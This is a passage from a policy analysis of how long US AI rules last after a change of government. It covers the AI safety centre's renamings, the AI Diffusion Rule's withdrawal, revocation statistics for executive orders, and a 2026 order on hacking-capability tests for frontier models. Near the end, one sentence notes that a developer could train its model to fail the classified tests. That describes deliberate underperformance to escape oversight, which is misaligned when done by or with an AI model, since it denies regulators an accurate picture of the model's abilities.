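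In May 2026 NIST also changed the name and scope of the institute's partner organisation, the AI Safety Consortium. It removed "Safety" from the name and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The consortium, a group of companies, universities and other bodies that advises on measurement, had launched in 2024 with about 200 members and grown to about 280. Its six areas of work still include risks and impacts, bias, and chemical and biological security. It is hard to tell whether much was lost, because FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of what the consortium had done before.

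The centre changed its name again after Trump signed Executive Order 14434 in late September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and by mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order covers only non-statutory documents, and for now it defines the new term by the existing statutory definition of AI. Trump could therefore rename the office by order, but the AI in Government Act, a statute, keeps its name. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November was close to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

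The centre's losses in 2026 had less to do with its name. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

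Control of the centre is moving too, through changes that did not need a vote in Congress. In October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, and its cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Cairncross lost his job in November.

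Some members of Congress want to give the centre a founding statute. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a similar section but gives the centre a different name. Neither appears to have become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects them to question how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the centre's independence.

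### Cloud customers and synthetic DNA

Foreign attackers sometimes rent American servers under false names. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and file the reports on AI training that section 4.2 of Biden's order called for. The department hadn't issued a final rule when Biden left office and apparently hasn't issued one since.

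In 2025, companies still had no duty to check the identities of their foreign cloud customers, but the revocation of Executive Order 14110 wasn't the reason. The checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. His revocation list in the Federal Register doesn't include that order, and the statute behind it, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is permanent, so the checks kept their legal basis. Trump had given the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule, but it took three years.

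Biden's order also covered companies that make DNA to order for laboratories. A customer could try to buy the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen, so many of them check orders against lists of known threats. No federal statute required them to. In April 2024, the White House science office issued a screening framework that relied on research funding instead. Scientists with federal grants would have to buy from companies that followed the framework, which gave companies a commercial reason to screen.

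The funding condition was due to start in late April 2025. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August without a new version, leaving laboratories without a clear text to follow. Screening remained a federal goal after Trump revoked Biden's order. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for making it a condition of federal research funding, with enforcement instead of voluntary assurances from the companies.

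### Whether a statutory basis made the difference

A statutory basis did not determine which of the five products of Biden's order survived its revocation.

| Product | Role of a statute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | Allowed it | Ended |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Allowed them | No final rule |
| Memorandum on agencies' use of AI | Required one | Replaced, with similar content |
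| AI Safety Institute | Did not establish it | Open, under its third name |
| DNA-screening framework | Did not require it | Sent back for revision |

Of these four measures, only the memorandum fits the pattern that rules backed by statute last longer. The reporting requirements for developers and the customer checks for cloud providers both had statutes behind them, but neither binds anyone now. The institute is still testing models, even though it had no statute of its own.

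A president can leave a power unused if the statute only allows its use, and nobody can sue to make the Commerce Department send out a survey. A document that a statute requires is harder to abandon, since Congress can point to a missed deadline. But OMB missed its first deadline by two and a half years with no obvious consequence, so even a requirement needs officials who are willing to carry it out.

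The administration's preferences explain most of the outcomes about as well. Trump had already endorsed principles for government AI, and his officials wanted a single office for companies to deal with. They had no evident use for reports from developers. Preferences don't explain everything either, because the cloud checks began with Trump and still never took effect. One revocation and five products are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

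Agencies' AI inventories will provide a better test. The 2022 act requires them for only five years, until about the start of 2028. M-25-21 also requires them and has no end date, so once the act's requirement expires, agencies will have to publish inventories only as long as the budget office keeps requiring them.

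## The AI Diffusion Rule: a regulation with a statutory basis, withdrawn within four months

Five days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated who could buy advanced American AI chips and where developers could send the weights of the most capable models. The Trump administration stopped the rule before any company had to comply, although it had looked more durable than the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. A new president could not end the rule by revoking an order, and its statutory basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no sunset clause.

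### What the rule controlled

The Export Control Reform Act gives the president power over exports of sensitive goods and technology, and the Commerce Department exercises most of that power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides which need a licence for which destinations. Before 2025, exporters needed licences to ship advanced AI chips to China and most of the Middle East, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

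The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual licences, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Some summaries count 19, probably because they include the United States. The bureau would refuse nearly every application for 25 embargoed destinations, most notably China. All other countries, including several members of the European Union, could buy chips up to a national cap.

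Small orders did not need a licence. Each year, a buyer could receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" (the bureau's measure of computing power) of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorization to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

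The rule also created the first US export controls on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied them to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as in Biden's order. Developers needed permission to send the weights abroad unless an exception applied, a heavier duty than the order's requirement to tell the government about a model.

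The bureau could amend the threshold like any other part of the regulation. The threshold would also rise in practice as open models improved, because the control excluded closed models less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. Restricting the weaker models would achieve little if foreign competitors could get better ones free. The exclusion had no effect in January 2025 because the largest known open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in training, which was below the threshold. But if a company later published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence.

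### From publication to non-enforcement

The bureau released the text on January 13, 2025, and published it on January 15 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply (BIS, 2025), and a year for some parts. The comment period ended on May 15, the same day as the 120-day deadline.

Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule would push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that it signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't count on American AI. The European Commission disliked having some EU members in the second tier, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Other AI companies supported the rule.

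On May 13, 118 days after publication and two days before the deadline, the department issued a press release saying the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

The regulation remained in place, though many people took the announcement for a repeal. The department's press release used the word "announced" for the rescission in its web version and "initiated" in the PDF. In January 2026 the department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

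Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the Commerce Department should have sent its announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The department replied that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO rejected that argument in May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). In an earlier case, the Education Department had spared student borrowers some penalties for 12 months, but their payments stayed due and interest kept running. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had suspended a whole set of licensing duties for everyone and had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, so the department had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

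The decision had little effect. The Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied with the Act's requirements. Warren put the decision in the Congressional Record (2026), but no member of Congress appears to have introduced a resolution to overturn the policy, and Trump could have vetoed any that passed.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to pursue export violations. A shipment in June 2025 could in theory lead to a penalty in early 2030, under a different president. The exporter would then have to contest the penalty, though its reliance on the department's own announcement would be a good defence.

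The bureau could presumably have avoided this confusion by formally suspending the Diffusion Rule, as it later did with another rule. On September 30, 2025, it published a rule extending some export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended that rule for a year, effective November 10, through a formal notice in the Federal Register. The bureau may have preferred to wait until it had a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, although that took another year.

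### The formal rescission and the replacement

The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in a new interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The bureau released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates it to November 19. By then the text of the Diffusion Rule had lasted 673 days, compared with 448 for Executive Order 14110, but its duties had never bound companies in practice. The bureau acknowledged in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

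For the 18 months between the press release and the new rule, the bureau relied mostly on its older controls and on guidance. On the day of the press release, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about training models for Chinese customers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed one of the older controls by ending the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to send certain chips to China, and took effect on the day of publication.

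The November rule deals with a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H100 chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations on that many chips would take roughly four years at full speed, so the new threshold covers far smaller projects than the old control on weights. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

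The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients whose suppliers report to the bureau. The deadline for comments is January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

The remote access rule has a less certain legal basis than the Diffusion Rule. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not done so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the existing statute supports everything in the rule. The bureau now maintains that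 its rules have barred these rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks.

### Why the usual protection failed

The Export Control Reform Act removes most of the obstacles, such as public comment and court review, that slow the repeal of an ordinary regulation. Section 1762 exempts actions under the act from the main rulemaking and court-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The exemption makes sense because export controls are part of foreign policy, and a few months' notice of a new restriction would give buyers time to stockpile.

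The exemption from notice and comment helps whichever administration is in office. Biden's officials could put the Diffusion Rule into effect days before they left without taking comments first, and Trump's officials could rescind it in the same way. In its decision, GAO cited the APA's notice-and-comment provisions as the steps the department would need to take and did not discuss the exemption. The department skipped those steps and invited comments afterwards.

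Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials have plainly exceeded their powers, though the latter rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the bureau's decision to blacklist it over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court held that the company couldn't sue under the APA and found no violation clear enough to justify blocking the decision.

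The exemption only partly explains how the Diffusion Rule ended. The bureau stopped enforcing the rule but didn't rescind it for a year and a half, and agencies can often stop enforcing a rule without a special exemption. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts generally can't review such decisions, although the Supreme Court left open whether they can when an agency's policy amounts to abandoning its statutory responsibilities. A blanket instruction never to enforce a rule is closer to that than a decision to drop one investigation. But a challenger would normally bring that argument under the APA, which the exemption rules out. A challenger would also need grounds to sue, and the companies that the rule regulated were mostly glad to see it go.

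The Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2024 reporting duty, has a narrower exemption. Its section 709 exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking provisions but imposes similar requirements. The agency must publish the regulation, allow at least 30 days for comments and respond to them in writing. It can postpone these steps only for a temporary regulation in urgent circumstances. Section 709 does not exempt regulations from the APA's court-review provisions.

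| | Ordinary agency rule | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments before a rule takes effect | Normally required | At least 30 days, unless urgent | Not required |
| Response to comments | Normally required | Required | Not required |
| Court review under the APA | Available | Not excluded | Excluded |

The Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers had a 30-day comment period. If the department had finished that rule, a new administration would probably have needed another comment period to repeal it, and a company or advocacy group with grounds to sue could have asked a court to examine the administration's reasons for the repeal. The rule would therefore have been harder to repeal than the Diffusion Rule, but about as easy to ignore, since the department could have stopped sending out the questions.

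### Statutes that permit and statutes that require

Both the Diffusion Rule and the reporting duty had a statutory basis, but the statutes only permitted them, so officials were free to drop them. If a statute requires a rule, an agency that withdraws it without replacing it breaks the law. Congress can also write the duty into the statute itself, which binds companies even if the agency issues no rule.

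The Export Control Reform Act requires the president to control exports but mostly lets officials choose the items, the destinations and the strictness of the controls. It did not require a worldwide licence for AI chips or a threshold for model weights. It gives officials less discretion over "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must run a process to identify these technologies and, at a minimum, require licences to send them to countries under a US embargo, although they still decide which technologies to identify.

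Two bills on rented chips differ in how easily a later administration could lift their restrictions. The Remote Access Security Act would permit the bureau to restrict rentals, so a later administration could drop the restrictions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as lawmakers revised it in November 2026, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If Congress enacted that ban, an administration that wanted to resume sales would need Congress to change the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying to attach parts of the act to the annual defence bill, and that the House leaders of both parties supported adding some kind of chip restrictions.

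A requirement also needs someone who can enforce it. If Congress ordered the bureau to write a rule but left section 1762 unchanged, outsiders could not use the APA to sue over a missed deadline or a weak rule. Congress would have to add a right to sue, or rely on hearings and budgets to pressure the department. Even a ban written into the statute would depend on the bureau to investigate violations.

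## Older risk rules set by executive order, and how often orders are revoked

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, a short time compared with the 33 years of Executive Order 12866, which makes agencies weigh the costs and benefits of their regulations. But 448 days seems less unusual compared with the history of a flood-safety order that presidents have issued, revoked, restored and revoked again since 2015. Both older orders deal with risk and contain numbers that later presidents changed or dropped. Two cases can't show what usually happens to an order, but political scientists have counted revocations going back to 1937.

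### A flood standard that changed with the president

An executive order that Jimmy Carter signed in 1977 still requires federal agencies to avoid building in floodplains when they have a practicable alternative. Agencies plan around the "base flood", the height that floodwater has a 1% chance of reaching in any given year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

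Barack Obama wanted a wider margin for buildings that taxpayers fund. On January 30, 2015, he signed Executive Order 13690, which set up the Federal Flood Risk Management Standard. An agency that built or paid for a project could use any of three methods to decide how high to build:

- Under the climate-informed method, it used the best available data on present and future flooding, including sea-level rise. This method had no fixed number.
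- Under the freeboard method, it built at least two feet above the base flood, or three feet for critical buildings such as hospitals.
- Under the third method, it built to the height that floodwater has a 0.2% chance of reaching in a year, which works out at about 6% over 30 years.

If the base flood at a site was 10 feet deep, the freeboard method would put an office's lowest floor at 12 feet and a hospital's at 13.

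Obama needed less legal authority for the flood standard than Joe Biden later needed for the AI reporting duty, because he was mostly telling agencies how to spend federal money. But the agencies still had to write the standard into their own regulations. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the housing department both proposed rules in 2016, and neither had finished by August 15, 2017, when Donald Trump revoked Obama's order as part of an order meant to speed up infrastructure permits. This was less than two weeks before Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston. The standard had formally lasted 928 days but had affected few projects.

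Parts of the standard returned even though the order was not reinstated. In February 2018, the housing department told states spending disaster aid for the 2017 hurricanes that rebuilt homes in the floodplain had to be raised at least two feet above the base flood elevation.

Biden restored the whole standard in May 2021, and this time the agencies finished their regulations. FEMA's took effect on September 9, 2024, more than three years after Biden signed the order. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after 1,341 days, in the same document that revoked Executive Order 14110. FEMA, which pays for much of the country's rebuilding after floods, stopped applying the standard that March, after about six and a half months, although its regulation had not been repealed.

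Supporters and opponents disagreed mainly about who should bear the cost. Home builders complained that extra height made housing more expensive. Supporters replied that the public pays twice when it funds a building in a floodplain and then pays to repair it. The argument remained unsettled from 2015 to 2025, so each new president followed his own party's position.

### The flood standard that stayed

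The 1% flood has been a national standard since the early 1970s. It is part of the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created through the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968. Under the act, residents can buy federal flood insurance only if their town or county adopts building rules for its floodplain.

The 1968 act requires officials to develop criteria for those local rules, and the officials, not Congress, chose the 1% flood. The figure is therefore part of an agency rule, and a later administration could have tried to change it through rulemaking. But the act would still have required criteria of some kind, and other rules had come to depend on the 1% figure. More than 22,000 communities have written the standard into their own ordinances. Since 1973, most mortgage lenders have also had to require flood insurance for buildings inside the mapped 1% zone. A new figure would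 require new maps and change voters' insurance bills.

The insurance has been less stable than the building standard. FEMA's authority to sell new policies expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has repeatedly let it lapse, including for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. The local ordinances remained in force during that lapse.

The statute is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Obama's standard was stricter, so it had more determined opponents, and the 1% standard may have lasted partly because it requires less. Many of the maps behind the 1% standard describe past floods better than future ones, a weakness Obama was trying to fix.

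Military construction offers a closer comparison. In August 2018, a year after he revoked Obama's order, Trump signed an annual defence authorization act that required new military buildings in the floodplain to stand at least two feet above the base flood, or three feet if they were critical to a mission. The revoked order had set the same margins. Trump's second revocation, in 2025, couldn't alter the military requirements because they were in a statute. However, they cover only one department, and they passed as a small part of a bill that Congress enacts every year.

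### Why both parties kept cost-benefit review

Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter had ordered agencies to study the economic effects of major regulations. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291, of February 1981, went much further. It required agencies to analyse any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and to send it to the White House budget office before publishing it. Unless a statute required otherwise, an agency could go ahead only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the costs.

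Many Democrats in Congress saw this as a way to delay health and safety rules behind closed doors. Clinton's replacement, Executive Order 12866 of September 1993, kept the central review and the $100 million threshold. It softened the test, requiring only that benefits "justify" costs, and told agencies to consider effects that are hard to put in dollars, such as fairness. Clinton also limited most reviews to 90 days and required more disclosure of who had lobbied the reviewers.

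Later presidents have mostly made small changes to the review under Executive Order 12866, and none of them has revoked the order. George W. Bush extended the review to agencies' guidance documents in 2007, and Obama cancelled that change in January 2009. In 2017 Trump added a separate order telling agencies to remove two regulations for every new one. Biden revoked that order on his first day in office.

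The dollar threshold has been less stable. In April 2023 Biden raised it from $100 million to $200 million and provided for an adjustment every three years to keep up with economic growth. The increase mostly made up for inflation since 1993, when $100 million bought about as much as $210 million did in 2023. Trump restored the $100 million threshold in January 2025, after 655 days. Reagan chose the same figure in 1981, but $100 million now buys less than a third of what it did then.

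The old system also had supporters outside the Democratic Party. The *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders* (2024), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had recommended revoking Biden's changes and reinstating Clinton's order.

The review has lasted partly because presidents of both parties gain from it. They are responsible for hundreds of agencies but can personally follow very little of what those agencies do, and the review lets their own staff see important rules and object before publication. Sharece Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University who studies revocations, argues in *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects* that presidents have institutional as well as partisan motives, so they tend to keep orders that add to their influence. In February 2025 Trump extended Clinton's order to independent regulators that earlier presidents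 had left out, such as the agency that oversees the stock market.

Cost-benefit review can also serve opposite policies. Obama's officials counted the worldwide damage from carbon emissions when they assessed climate rules, while officials in Trump's first term counted only the damage inside the United States. Counting only domestic damage made the same rules look much less worthwhile. Each administration could keep the review and change its result by changing the instructions for the analysis.

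The system also has support from a statute, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. The act created the office that reviews the rules, so each new president inherits its staff, but it doesn't require cost-benefit review. Senators tried to put a general cost-benefit test into law in 1995 but were stopped by a filibuster, and Clinton's order is still in force more than 30 years later.

The AI reporting duty had little of this support. Officials learned from the reports what private companies were doing, but the reports gave the president no new control over his own agencies.

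### How often presidents revoke orders

Lowande and Poznansky report in *Executive Action that Lasts* that presidents signed about 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and that roughly 1,600 of them, about a quarter, had been revoked. Only about 11% of non-ceremonial orders ended in the presidential term after the one they were signed in. Executive Order 14110 ended unusually early by historical standards.

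Even a quarter overstates how often presidents reverse one another. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Those revocations make up about 23% of the total in the data that scholars had used until then.

Thrower built that earlier dataset for *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), which covered orders from 1937 to 2013. She used survival analysis, which here estimates the chance that an order still in force will end in a given year. Orders were more likely to end when the sitting president disagreed ideologically with the one who signed them. She also argued that a president who signs an order while the other party controls part of Congress tends to choose a more moderate policy, which later presidents have less reason to revoke.

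Lowande and Poznansky rechecked the data and found errors, including 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors left the results broadly similar. More seriously, most of the effects could become positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other variables they included in the analysis. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best.

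They therefore tested only whether an order ended in the next full term. A change of party in the White House raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points, and an order signed when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress was about 3 percentage points more likely to end. Both differences are large compared with the average chance of 11%.

Orders that directly moved, sold or assigned government property or staff were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to end. If a president has already sold a piece of land, a successor gains little by cancelling the order to sell it.

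In 2015 Obama recalled grenade launchers, tracked armoured vehicles and some other military surplus that the government had lent to local police. Police departments returned the equipment within six months, and the military destroyed much of it. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up some of the vehicles in target practice. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but the recalled vehicles were gone, and the amount of equipment in circulation didn't generally increase.

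Biden signed Executive Order 14110 while Republicans controlled the House, a condition associated with orders lasting longer. But two other characteristics are associated with orders ending sooner: his successor came from the other party, and the reporting would stop if officials did not keep asking for information.

### The recent rise in revocations

Historical averages may be a poor guide to the present. *Between Two Fires*, a later paper by Thrower, counts how many of their predecessors' orders three presidents revoked on taking office. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* gives figures for the two most recent changes of president, and these are higher. The periods differ somewhat, but the increase is too large to be explained by that difference.

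| President | Period | Predecessor's orders revoked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | First year, 2001 | 25 | *Between Two Fires* |
| Barack Obama | First year, 2009 | 9 | *Between Two Fires* |
| Donald Trump | On taking office, 2017 | 11 | *Between Two Fires* |
| Joe Biden | First 100 days, 2021 | 42 | Lawfare |
| Donald Trump | January and February 2025 | 91 | Lawfare |

Biden signed 162 executive orders, and Trump had revoked 56% of them by the end of February 2025, so it was quite normal for the AI order to be revoked.

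A larger share of Trump's own first-term orders survived. One public list shows that 72 of the 220, or 33%, were no longer in force by January 2025, four years after he left office. He had revoked a few of those himself. Biden kept Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, along with many sanctions orders and routine ones on matters such as federal pay.

James Pfiffner, a scholar of the presidency, found that the average yearly number of reversals of executive orders differed little after a change of party, according to George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017). The two changes of party since then look different, with mass revocations on the first day. It is too early to tell whether this has become normal or reflects the rivalry between two presidents, but a company deciding how much to invest in complying with a new order would be sensible to assume it has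 become normal.

Presidents also change orders without revoking them. *Between Two Fires* reports that later presidents changed half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Amendments were usually small, and fewer than 1% of them essentially rewrote an order.

### How often Congress changes laws and programmes

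Statutes are less permanent than often assumed. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress commonly restructures or ends them. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4–5% chance of changing substantially or ending, including a 1% chance of ending, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

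If those risks stayed constant for the whole decade, about 10% of programmes would end in that time, and between 34% and 40% would either change or end. After that, programmes became safer, partly because the people who ran them and the groups that benefited had time to organize in their defence. Programmes were most at risk when Congress was very different from the one that had created them. When the party that had been in the majority lost about 10% of its seats, spending on programmes fell by around 4%.

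The figures for orders and programmes measure different things and can be compared only roughly. About 11% of orders ended in the next presidential term, one to seven years after they were signed. At a 1% yearly risk, between 1% and 7% of young programmes would end over the same span. Orders seem more fragile, but the difference is smaller than one might expect, given that a president can end an order with a signature while ending a programme takes an act of Congress. Programmes also have an advantage over reporting duties because they usually pay somebody.

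For regulatory laws, amendment is the more relevant measure. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant laws Congress later amended. They found that laws written by a diverse coalition were less durable than laws written by a strong, unified coalition, which could entrench what it wanted. In a later project, described on the grants database Grantome, they found that Congress was quicker to amend laws passed under divided government.

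Executive orders show the opposite pattern, lasting longer if a president signs them under divided government. A president acting alone may moderate an order to avoid a fight with Congress. A divided Congress has to bargain over a law, and a later majority may want to undo the parts its side conceded. Most major federal laws on AI would need votes from both parties to pass the Senate, so they could well be amended early. But even a heavily amended law can still impose its main duty, unlike a revoked order.

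Maltzman and Shipan note that people have less reason to invest in complying with a law if they expect Congress to repeal or revise it soon. An AI developer could reasonably hire staff to prepare quarterly reports under a law that it expects to last ten years, but put off hiring them under an order that it expects to be revoked after the next election.

### Why the lifespans are not directly comparable

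Presidents often issue executive orders because Congress won't pass what they want. Policies that become statutes usually had enough support to pass both chambers, and that support helps protect them later. Policies set by executive order often lack that support, so they would be more vulnerable whatever their legal form.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a contested policy has a 50% chance of ending within ten years and an uncontested one has a 10% chance, whether they are set by order or by statute. If 80% of orders and 20% of statutes deal with contested policies, then 42% of orders will end within ten years, compared with 18% of statutes. Orders would seem much less durable only because a larger share of them deal with contested policies.

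It is unclear how much a hostile Congress leads presidents to rely on executive orders. Presidents sign fewer orders under divided government, although they should sign more if orders were mainly a way around Congress. Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can’t check executive powers* (2019) describes this as a persistent puzzle. Presidents may hold back partly because Congress can retaliate, for instance by cutting an agency's budget. They may also use less visible methods. Jon Rogowski, a political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), counts other tools besides executive orders and finds that presidents act alone quite often, especially under divided government.

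Routine orders create a bias in the other direction. Many executive orders set pay scales or decide who runs a department if its head resigns. No successor bothers to revoke these, so orders as a group look more durable than the controversial ones are. The 11% figure leaves out purely ceremonial orders but still includes many routine ones.

An order can also affect whether later presidents keep it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to question the usual assumption that orders are easier to reverse than laws. In the model, a group too weak to get a law through Congress may benefit from a sympathetic president's order, grow stronger, and face less opposition when the next president takes office. The AI reporting duty was unlikely to build support this way. Its costs fell on a few large companies, its benefits were spread across the whole public, and the reports were confidential,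 so almost nobody outside the government would have noticed if they had stopped.

Scholars have studied the survival of executive orders surprisingly little. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower recounts that a colleague cited her own article as one of the only studies of it. Better evidence would come from similar policies that exist as both executive orders and statutes, but there aren't many. The two-foot flood margin is one example, and rules against discrimination at work are another. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans such discrimination for most employers. In September 1965, Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 banned it for federal contractors, who could lose their contracts for violations.

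Brookings' *An executive order explainer* notes that Johnson's order stayed in force for 59 years under every president, including Trump in his first term. It lasted longer than most statutes go without major amendment, and large companies built whole departments to comply with it. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the second day of his second term, but the same contractors must still obey Title VII, which is a statute.

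## The executive order and industry accord of 2026

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, 498 days after he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI. It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

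The main change was in what the models could do. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of these flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company first gave the model to about 50 organizations, and announced an expansion to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct response to the national security risks of advanced models.

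### A threshold based on hacking ability

Executive Order 14409 deals with "covered frontier models", which it defines by hacking ability rather than by a compute threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and set the level of ability above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

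Testing for hacking ability measures the danger more directly than counting operations does. The NSA could cover a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers and leave out a much larger one that isn't. It can also presumably adjust the threshold as models improve without a new presidential order, so the threshold should stay useful longer than one fixed at 10^26 operations.

The disadvantage of a test of hacking ability is that the government finds out about models later. Biden's reporting duty could cover planned models because it used a compute threshold. Developers can ask the NSA about models "under development", so a model may be tested before it is finished, but not before training begins.

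The secrecy of the tests is another drawback. A developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA chose a sensible level or treated two competitors alike. The government has a decent case for keeping the tests classified, since attackers could learn from published tests which abilities worry it most, and a developer could train its model to fail them.

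The new category is also much narrower. It covers only models that are good at hacking, while Biden's definition also covered models that could help people make biological weapons or evade human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as getting models to act in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

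### Thirty days of voluntary access

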